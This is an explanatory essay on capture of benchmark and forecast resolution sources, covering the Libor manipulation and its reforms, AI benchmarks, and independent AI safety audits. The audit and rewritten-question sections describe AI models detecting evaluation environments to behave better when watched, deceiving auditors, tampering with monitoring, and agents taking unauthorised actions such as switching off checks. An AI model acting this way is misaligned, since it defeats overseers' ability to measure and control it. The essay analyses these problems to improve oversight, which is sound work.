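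Barclays paid penalties of £59.5 million in the UK and $360 million in the United States for manipulating Libor and similar rates. Penalties on banks and brokers for such manipulation eventually reached roughly $9 billion worldwide.

### The convictions that did not last

The UK's Serious Fraud Office also prosecuted individuals and obtained nine convictions, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Criminal proceedings/matters concluded* (2025). The best-known defendant was Tom Hayes, a former UBS and Citigroup trader, who served five and a half years in prison.

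On 23 July 2025 the UK Supreme Court, in *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025), unanimously quashed the convictions of Hayes and Carlo Palombo, a former Barclays trader. The court reasoned that a bank's answer to the Libor question was a matter of opinion. A bank might reasonably think it could borrow at anything from 5.08% to 5.11%, and a submission within that range was false only if the submitter didn't believe it. Hayes admitted asking for figures that helped his trading but said he had meant figures within the honest range. The trial judge had told the jury that, as a matter of law, a submission influenced by trading advantage could not be genuine, but this was a question of fact that the jury should have decided.

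The court found "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes, so the decision doesn't establish that he was innocent, but the prosecutors decided against a retrial. The Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Court of Appeal praises CCRC as five city traders' convictions are quashed* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeal quashed five more convictions on 7 October 2026. Harris-Davison's *Former City trader's rate rigging conviction overturned* (2026) reports that two days later it quashed the conviction of Christian Bittar, a former Deutsche Bank trader who had pleaded guilty. By then, eight of the nine convictions had been quashed.

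The court's distinction is hard to apply to the evidence from Barclays. The submitter who wrote that 4.91% was what he "should be posting" seems to have submitted a figure he didn't believe. But one Barclays submitter told investigators that he had moved figures by a basis point or two for the traders and still thought the bank could have borrowed at those rates. Whether that was fraud depends on what he believed at the time. The regulator fined Barclays for failing to observe proper market conduct, which didn't require proof that anyone had lied. A metric owner that asks for opinions can therefore enforce a rule against listening to interested parties much more easily than a rule against dishonest answers.

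### The 2013 principles

Wheatley's final report, in September 2012, recommended taking Libor away from the BBA and making banks support their submissions with relevant transactions. A subsidiary of the exchange company ICE took over administering Libor in 2014. By then, Parliament had made manipulating Libor a specific crime, and the administrator published each bank's submissions only after three months, which weakened banks' incentive to submit rates that made them look healthy.

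The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), to which most national securities regulators belong, then wrote rules for financial benchmarks in general. IOSCO's *Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2013) contains 19 of them. Those that bear most on the Libor case are:

| Subject | What IOSCO asks of the administrator | Libor before the reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Take responsibility for the whole process and have a separate body oversee it | The chair and deputies of the oversight committee came from panel banks |
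| Conflicts of interest | Disclose and manage them, and don't reward staff according to the benchmark's level | Submitters took requests from traders |
| Data | Anchor the benchmark in real transactions between independent parties | Banks could answer without any |
| Method | Publish enough detail for users to judge it | The question and the averaging were public, but each bank chose its own way of answering |
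| Changes | Explain material changes in advance and consult users | The BBA consulted in 2008 and kept the process |
| Audit | Appoint an independent auditor and keep records for five years | Checks looked mainly for slips and large jumps |
| Ending | Have a written plan, and encourage users to put fallbacks in their contracts | Many contracts assumed that Libor would always exist |

Under the rule on data, an administrator should generally prefer completed transactions to firm offers, and firm offers to expert judgement, but may use judgement when there is too little trading. It should then state how far it relied on judgement each time it publishes the benchmark. This disclosure would have shown in 2008 that several Libor rates were almost entirely opinion, but it would not have fixed the shortage of transactions.

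Consultation also has limits, because the users who reply are often interested parties. IOSCO asks administrators to publish the responses unless a respondent wants confidentiality, so outsiders can at least see who wanted a change.

The principles are voluntary, so an administrator that ignored them risked its reputation but not a fine. The law firm CMS's *IOSCO* (2013) notes that IOSCO expected administrators to declare within a year whether they complied. IOSCO also planned its own review within 18 months.

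### The EU turns principles into law, then narrows it

The EU Benchmarks Regulation, adopted in 2016 and mostly in force from 2018, gave similar rules legal force. Administrators needed authorisation or registration. Banks, funds and other supervised firms in the EU could use only approved benchmarks and had to keep written plans in case a benchmark changed or ended. If banks tried to leave the panel of a "critical" benchmark, regulators could make them keep contributing for a limited time. The EU regulation covers the organisation that produces the number, whereas the American listing rule for event contracts puts its main duty on the exchange that offers the contract.

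The original regulation covered thousands of benchmarks, many of them small share indices. EU legislators concluded that it burdened smaller administrators out of proportion to any risk they posed. Since 1 January 2026, under an amendment published in May 2025, the main rules have covered only critical and significant benchmarks, two kinds of EU climate benchmark and certain commodity benchmarks. The regulation no longer applies to "non-significant" benchmarks at all, according to the law firm Ashurst. Regulators can still designate a benchmark as significant, and administrators can opt in, according to CMS.

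A benchmark is significant if contracts and funds worth more than €50 billion in the EU use it. FX News Group's *Danish regulator receives notification of CIBOR as significant benchmark* reports that CIBOR, Denmark's interbank rate, meets this threshold and remains under supervision. A threshold based on this amount makes sense because the gain from manipulation (G) grows with it. But one basis point on €40 billion is still €4 million a year, and the administrator of a benchmark that size now has fewer legal duties, even though someone could profit from manipulating it.

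### Rates built on transactions

Banks made few of the loans that Libor was supposed to measure, and reform couldn't change that. By one Federal Reserve estimate, large banks' three-month borrowing of this kind came to about $500 million on a typical day, while contracts worth some $200 trillion were tied to dollar Libor. In July 2017 Andrew Bailey, the head of the UK regulator, announced that the regulator would not make banks keep submitting rates after 2021.

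American regulators and banks had just chosen a replacement, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR). The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has published it since April 2018, calculating it from actual overnight loans backed by US government bonds, usually more than $1 trillion of them a day. Roughly, the New York Fed sorts the loans by interest rate and takes the median, weighted by dollars lent.

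Anyone who wants to lower SOFR has to lend real money at below-market rates. If the market has $1 trillion of ordinary loans and a manipulator adds $10 billion at very low rates, the median moves to what was the 49.5th percentile, which would usually change the rate very little. Lending $10 billion at one percentage point below the market also costs about $278,000 in lost interest each night, whereas a Libor submitter could move the rate more, at no cost, by typing in a different number.

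Europe kept Euribor but changed it to be based on transactions, with estimates from related deals when there are too few transactions. A panel rate can therefore continue if there is still enough borrowing to support it.

### Moving the old contracts

Many existing contracts had no usable fallback. Some derivatives contracts required the parties to telephone dealers for quotes, which would hardly have worked if thousands of firms had called on the same morning. Many floating-rate bonds would have fallen back on the last published Libor until maturity. Three-month dollar Libor was about 5.5% when its panel closed on 30 June 2023, so a bond paying Libor plus 1% would have paid a fixed rate of about 6.5%. Amending such a bond often required every holder's consent.

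ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade body, dealt with most derivatives through a protocol that took effect in January 2021. A firm signed once, and the new fallback then applied to its existing contracts with every other signatory. SOFR is normally lower than Libor because the loans behind it are overnight and secured, so the fallback added a fixed amount. For three-month dollar Libor this was 0.26161 percentage points, the median gap between the two rates over the five years to March 2021, which neither side could influence because it was calculated from past data.

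Congress passed the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act in March 2022 for contracts that nobody could easily amend. Where a contract had no workable fallback, the Act replaced Libor with a SOFR-based rate plus the same fixed amounts, and it protected people from lawsuits for applying the replacement. For contracts that still needed a published number, the UK regulator required ICE to keep publishing a "synthetic" Libor, calculated by formula without bank submissions. The regulator ended the last dollar versions in September 2024.

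### Cost and remaining objections

Twelve years passed between Wheatley's first paper and the end of synthetic Libor. Banks, companies and funds spent much of that time finding old contracts, rewriting them and changing their software. Most firms didn't publish what this work cost, so there is no reliable total.

The fixed adjustment of 0.26 points also benefits one party at the other's expense whenever the gap between Libor and SOFR would have been different. If the gap would have been 0.10 points, the borrower on a $100 million loan overpays by about $160,000 a year. If it would have been wider than 0.26 points, the lender loses money.

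SOFR can also jump for reasons unrelated to most borrowers. On 17 September 2019, a shortage of cash in the market for these loans pushed it from 2.43% to 5.25% in one day. Contracts normally use an average or a compounded rate, and over 90 days a one-day jump of that size adds only about 0.03 percentage points. But with compounding, a borrower usually doesn't know the exact payment until near the end of the period. CME, a futures exchange, publishes a forward-looking "term" version that removes this uncertainty, but it is based on futures prices, not on the overnight loans.

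Smaller American banks raised a more serious objection, that SOFR doesn't rise when banks become riskier. In October 2008 three-month dollar Libor stood more than 3.5 percentage points above expected overnight rates. At that gap, a bank that had lent $100 million at SOFR plus 0.26 points while its own funding costs followed Libor would have been short by more than $800,000 over a quarter.

Several companies therefore offered rates that include bank credit risk. In July 2023 IOSCO reviewed two of them and warned that, as with Libor, a small amount of trading might support a very large volume of contracts. Bloomberg closed its rate, BSBY, in November 2024. Banks that want protection against increases in their own borrowing costs now mostly have to build it into the margin they charge, because the market where those costs could be measured has too little trading to support a benchmark.

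## What makes a resolution source hard to capture

The table puts the nine cases side by side.

| Case | Who measures | Who pays | Discretion | What outsiders can check | What failed | Repair so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger levels | The AI company | The AI company | Very wide | Published test results | Categories vanished while forecasts were open | Outside reviews, some legal duties |
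| AGI clause | OpenAI's board, later a panel | Undisclosed | Very wide | Almost nothing | No neutral way to apply the definition | Fixed dates |
| Compute and perplexity | The AI company | The AI company | Moderate | Rough estimates of compute | Compute thresholds fell behind training methods | EU inspection powers |
| Arena | Arena, mostly from users' votes | AI developers | Moderate | Software, some of the votes | Developers published the best of many private tests | Labels on new scores, release rules |
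| FrontierMath | Epoch AI | OpenAI | Small | Scores, but few questions | Hidden sponsor, errors in 42% of problems | Disclosure, corrected version |
| Prediction markets | Outside publishers | The publishers | Small for readings, wide for disputes | Most readings, afterwards | Edited map, suspect sensor, last-second trades | Price averages, notes on edits |
| Charts and bestseller lists | Magazines, newspapers, trade bodies | The compilers | Wide | Rankings, but not every rule | False sales reports, shifting rules | Barcode data, some published codes |
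| Credit ratings | Rating agencies | Bond issuers | Wide | Defaults, years later | Inflated CDO ratings | Fewer federal rules use ratings |
| Libor | Panel banks | Run by the banks' trade body | Wide | Submissions, but not true borrowing costs | Submissions that suited the banks | Rates built on transactions |

In most of these cases, someone with a stake in the answer could change it easily, often without breaking a rule. OpenAI rewrote its danger categories while people were forecasting them, and its board could once have declared AGI based on its own reading of a loose definition. A developer could leave a teacher model's compute out of its total, test 27 variants on Arena before making one public, or practise on a benchmark whose answers it owned. One edit to a map was enough to show a false advance at Myrnohrad. Record companies helped write the rules that keep AI songs off the charts,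 bond issuers could drop a strict rating agency for a small fee, and a Libor submitter could enter a different number.

A second measurement often exposed the problem. Barcode scanners showed what shop employees had missed, a comparison with Moody's ratings showed what happened to S&P's when issuers began to pay, and Epoch AI's test gave o3 a lower score than OpenAI had announced. Danger levels rarely get a second measurement, and AGI never had one, so mistakes there are harder to find.

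The repairs worked best where the source reported a measurement, such as a price. Polymarket fixed its Bitcoin contracts about six weeks after researchers published the evidence. Where the source gave a judgement, the most successful repairs removed the judgement. Microsoft and OpenAI used dates instead of a judgement about whether AGI had been reached, and regulators replaced dollar Libor with a rate based on actual loans. Claims about AI safety are harder to repair this way because nobody has a measurement that could replace a judgement about catastrophic risk.

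### Rules to settle in advance

Tying a claim to one version of the method and keeping a dated snapshot of the result protects the claim from later rule changes. But it also preserves mistakes, such as the errors in the original FrontierMath problems. The metric's owner can also stop using that version, as the forecasts on OpenAI's persuasion score showed.

Someone other than the metric owner should take the snapshot, and the criteria should say where it will be stored. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 forecasting questions and resolve them months later. One question asked whether a US government page would list certain grants by the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes found archived copies of the page from the right period, while Gemini 3 Pro looked at the current page and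 relied on its "last updated" date.

A correction period leaves time to find false readings. The advance at Myrnohrad was gone from the map by the next morning, so a delay of two days would have been enough. The corrected figure for OpenAI's revenue came eight days after the end of September, so a bet that closed on 30 September would have needed a correction period of more than a week. Holding $1 million for two weeks costs about $1,900 in interest at 5% a year, which is little compared with a wrong payout. The losing side will use that time to look for any correction that helps it, so the criteria should allow only corrections of mistakes in applying the fixed method.

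Naming a fallback source helps when the original source disappears or never publishes. An expert checked 100 of the questions in the study by Bosse and colleagues and found three that nobody could resolve because the data was missing. In one case a government shutdown had stopped the data collection, and in the other two the named source didn't publish the figure at all. Question writers can prevent the second problem by checking that the source has published such a figure before.

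A badly chosen fallback gives someone a reason to make the first source unusable. Suppose a developer and a sceptic each stake $1 million on whether the developer's model will pass a test, and by autumn the developer has a 20% chance of winning. Its expected payout is $400,000. If the fallback is a refund, the developer gains $600,000 by refusing to let anyone run the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do. A contract can likewise resolve against the side that withholds the data.

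### Keeping the metric owner independent

Bond issuers pay rating agencies and AI developers pay Arena, so both metric owners depend on the companies they measure. A pooled fund could collect a levy from every developer and assign an evaluator to each model, much as Al Franken's proposed board would have assigned rating agencies. A $1 million audit is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that earns $50 billion but would be a serious expense for a start-up, so the levy should rise with revenue. Large developers would then want influence over the fund. Like Franken's board, the fund would also have to track its evaluators' past findings and drop evaluators with poor records.

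A neutral custodian, such as a university or government laboratory with no model in the ranking, could hold the questions and test every model under the same conditions. This would address the main complaint about FrontierMath, that one developer had most of the answers. Developers would worry that their unreleased models could be stolen. Brundage and colleagues describe a sealed computing environment that protects both the model and the test. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Secrecy also excludes people who might find errors. OpenAI found some of FrontierMath's errors because it could see the answers, so a custodian would have to pay its own reviewers.

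To prevent selective publication, a ranking could make developers register every variant before testing. It would publish the number of variants immediately and all their scores when one of them went on sale. Readers could then allow for luck, which adds about 22 points on average to the best score among 27 identical models if each score has a standard error of 11 points. Developers would object that registration reveals their plans, and they could avoid registering variants by testing them on their own panels of users. Even then, luck would inflate the published score less, because Arena would score the chosen variant only on votes cast after it was chosen.

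### Smaller prizes and larger penalties

In the opening example, flooding the source with harmless sessions paid off for the company once more than $500,000 depended on the result. Capping that amount at $400,000 would remove the motive, but if ten exchanges each applied the cap separately, up to $4 million could depend on the same source. Exchanges would have to share their totals, which would still leave out private bets, share prices and the advertising value of a good score. A low cap also gives traders less reason to research the question, which makes the market price less informative.

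How well a penalty deters cheating depends on the chance of getting caught. With a $2 million contract, the company in the example would expect to gain $800,000 by cheating, or $700,000 after the $100,000 cost. If it has a 10% chance of getting caught, only a penalty above $7 million deters it. If the chance is 50%, a penalty above $1.4 million is enough. Spending money on detection may therefore achieve more than raising the fine. The Libor prosecutions showed how hard it is to prove that someone gave a dishonest opinion. A rule that bans a metric owner's staff from trading on its figures is much easier to enforce. Neither penalties nor trading bans prevent honest errors, or capture in which nobody breaks a rule.

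### Who decides when the criteria run out

Some disputes need a judge. OpenAI and Microsoft never announced who would sit on their AGI panel, and the anonymous token holders who settle Polymarket disputes may have bets on the result. A panel that names its members and publishes their financial ties and its reasons would be easier to trust, and its earlier decisions would help people write clearer questions.

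Forecasters have tried something close to this with the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of volunteers with technical expertise in AI who offered to settle questions for any forecasting project and kept a public database of verdicts. The council could settle questions that no published figure answers. For example, someone in 2000 might have predicted that by 2020 an AI could become superhuman at the board game Othello just by playing against itself. The technology probably allowed it, but a strict resolver would have to say No if nobody had built the system, while the council could judge whether it would have worked.

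The organisers could also choose judges at random for each verdict, which would make lobbying harder. Still, many people with the right expertise work for AI companies or own shares in them, and volunteers can handle only a limited number of disputes. Forecasters have to predict the judges' opinions as well as the technology.

Metaculus annuls questions that it can't resolve. *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, from the forecasting company FutureSearch, puts the share of questions annulled at roughly 8% and attributes it to "ambiguity or other issues". Questions that depend on an AI company's own reports may go unresolved more often. Of the four that the AI Digest asked about OpenAI's danger levels, one ended without an answer and another very nearly did.

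FutureSearch estimates that 3.9% of its own machine-written questions need annulment, a lower rate than Metaculus's, but the estimate is based on three cases in 100 and has a 95% interval of 1.1% to 8.4%. Outside forecasters who reviewed 149 of the questions rejected 12 (8%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. A low annulment rate can also result from careless checking. The three Gemini agents that did most of the resolving would have annulled none of the 1,499 questions, because they tended to accept search results without checking whether the criteria allowed that source.

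### Auditors inside AI companies

These remedies can't do much when the evidence is inside an AI company and outsiders can't see it. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, launched AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for independent safety audits, as reported by Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. The paper by Brundage and colleagues divides audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

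| Level | Typical audit | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, one system | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2 | Months, several systems, staff interviews | Negligence, cherry-picked test results | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | During 2026 |
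| AAL-3 | Several years, access to everything | Most concealment, large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, several separate teams | Deliberate deception, even small secret runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

The paper calls the cost figures very uncertain, and the 2027 dates assumed large investments soon after publication. Its many co-authors include staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably do some of the auditing, so they have an interest in the proposal too.

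An AAL-2 auditor checks that the tested model is the one the company has deployed, which would have caught the mismatch over Llama 4 Maverick. But the first two levels largely assume that the company isn't trying to deceive anyone. In an interview for the legal site Lawfare, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner during emissions tests. An accurate audit of one model can also give a misleading picture of the company, for instance if the public chatbot is well controlled but the company uses a riskier model internally. The paper therefore recommends that auditors examine the company as a whole.

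In September, Anthropic's chief executive made a related proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling on AI companies to give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included embedded evaluators and auditing among five principles for legislation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a strong argument for working inside the company. It points out that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to do this kind of work when it wrote that, but its point about timing still holds.

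Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work inside the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people. To assess how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used free computing tokens from Anthropic.

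In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. A contract with a threshold of 2 would have resolved No on the public statement, and readers of that statement would not have known how close the estimate was to the threshold.

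METR also independently assessed one of Anthropic's thresholds, which has happened for few danger levels. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

However, other people can't check METR's reading. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say only that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. When a committee of the British parliament asked about the redactions, Anthropic's White (2026) replied on 4 December that the company could not share the full report even with the committee. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Some of the secrecy is reasonable, but Brundage and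 colleagues suggest giving complete reports to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator, so that a public body could check the evidence without publishing it.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that there is much to audit yet. AI companies rarely make precise safety claims that someone could verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. An AI auditor often has to rely on judgement where a financial auditor could apply an accounting standard. If the evidence also stays secret, other researchers can't use it to develop better standards. This objection applies mainly to the risk of losing control of AI. An auditor can already check whether a company ran the tests it described or counted its training compute correctly.

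The evaluators' dependence on the company is harder to fix. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges is right that the comparison with banks currently fails, because a bank can't make its supervisor leave, but a law could give AI evaluators the same protection. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a similar doubt about industry self-regulation, and notes that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his proposal.

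OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but finds that they have less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

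### Three sources and one gatekeeper

Combining several evaluators sounds like a natural safeguard. Suppose three of them measure the same quantity, each has a 10% chance of being corrupted, and corruption always pushes the figure in the same direction. The median is wrong only if at least two are corrupted. If the three fail independently, the probability is

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

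Using the median of three evaluators lowers the risk from 10% to 2.8%, and using five lowers it to 0.9%. Anyone who wants to corrupt the median of three also has to influence two organisations instead of one.

The benefit shrinks if all three evaluators depend on the same company for access. In the next table, each evaluator still has a 10% chance of being wrong, but part of that risk comes from the company withholding an important file from all of them.

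| Chance that missing evidence misleads all three | Chance that any one evaluator is wrong | Chance that the median is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 2.8% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.8% |
| 8% | 10% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, two of the three evaluators add nothing. In a small real example from the study by Bosse and colleagues, two of the three Gemini agents had identical instructions and disagreed with each other on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the third, which had different instructions, on about 100. All three had the same bias against annulling questions, so no vote among them could have corrected it. Every annulment came from another model, Claude Opus 4.5.

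Less accurate sources can be worth including if they don't need the company's permission. Suppose one evaluator inside the company is wrong 10% of the time, and two outside groups working from public data are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the median of the three is wrong 7.2% of the time. This panel is slightly better than one made up of three insiders who have an 8% chance of all missing the same file.

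### One weak question, rewritten

People could disagree about almost every word of the question "Will the leading model be safe by Arena's index at year end?" Arena has already changed the definitions behind its Alignment Index once, and the index is a relative score, so it can't show whether any model is safe. The version below therefore uses Arena's agent sessions instead of the index. Its numbers are illustrative.

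| Part of the question | Rewritten rule |
|---|---|
| "the leading model" | The released model with the highest average unrounded score on Arena's text ranking, style control on, in seven daily snapshots from 1 to 7 December 2027. Preliminary scores don't count. |
| "safe" | Reviewers find an unauthorised action in at most 30 of 3,000 agent sessions. |
| What is unauthorised | The agent deletes, sends, buys or publishes something, or switches off a check, and nothing the user wrote permits it. Harm is not required. Undecided cases count as unauthorised. |
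| "by Arena's index" | A university draws the sessions at random from Arena's logs, with at most five from any user. Three organisations with no income from Arena or a ranked developer review each session, and the majority decides. They publish their names and their reasons in disputed cases. |
| "at year end" | The sessions take place from 8 to 31 December 2027. The reviewers publish by 31 January 2028. |
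| Changes and corrections | The definitions stay as archived on the day the question opens. For 14 days after publication, anyone may report a mistake in applying them. |
| Missing data | If the developer blocks the review, the answer is No. If Arena closes or withholds the logs, the question is void. |
| Stakes | At most $100,000 in total. Staff of Arena, the developers and the reviewers may not bet. |

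The limit on sessions per user guards against the kind of distortion that one person caused in the Transluce data, and the week of snapshots guards against a burst of false votes. At five minutes a session, the reviewers would need about 750 hours. This would cost $75,000 at an assumed $100 an hour, which is almost as much as the maximum stake. That is hard to justify for a single bet, but reasonable if many forecasters use the same result or a safety commitment depends on it.

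A sample of 3,000 sessions separates good models from bad ones fairly well. A model that oversteps in 0.5% of sessions would almost never fail, and one that oversteps in 1.5% would pass about 1% of the time. A model at exactly 1% would have a roughly even chance of passing, and no wording can change that without more sessions.

The rewrite still depends on Arena, which earns money from developers and would have to agree to hand over the logs. All three reviewers would read the same logs, so they would all miss anything Arena left out. Arena could probably share only the sessions of users who consent, and those users may give their agents safer tasks. A model might also detect Arena's environment and behave better there than elsewhere.

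The rule also counts a deleted draft and a disastrous attack as one case each. Resolving the question to No after any severe action would help, but finding none in 3,000 sessions would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about one in 1,000. At that rate, ten million sessions could still include up to about 10,000 severe actions. The most capable model in December 2027 may also be unreleased, in which case it would not be on Arena.
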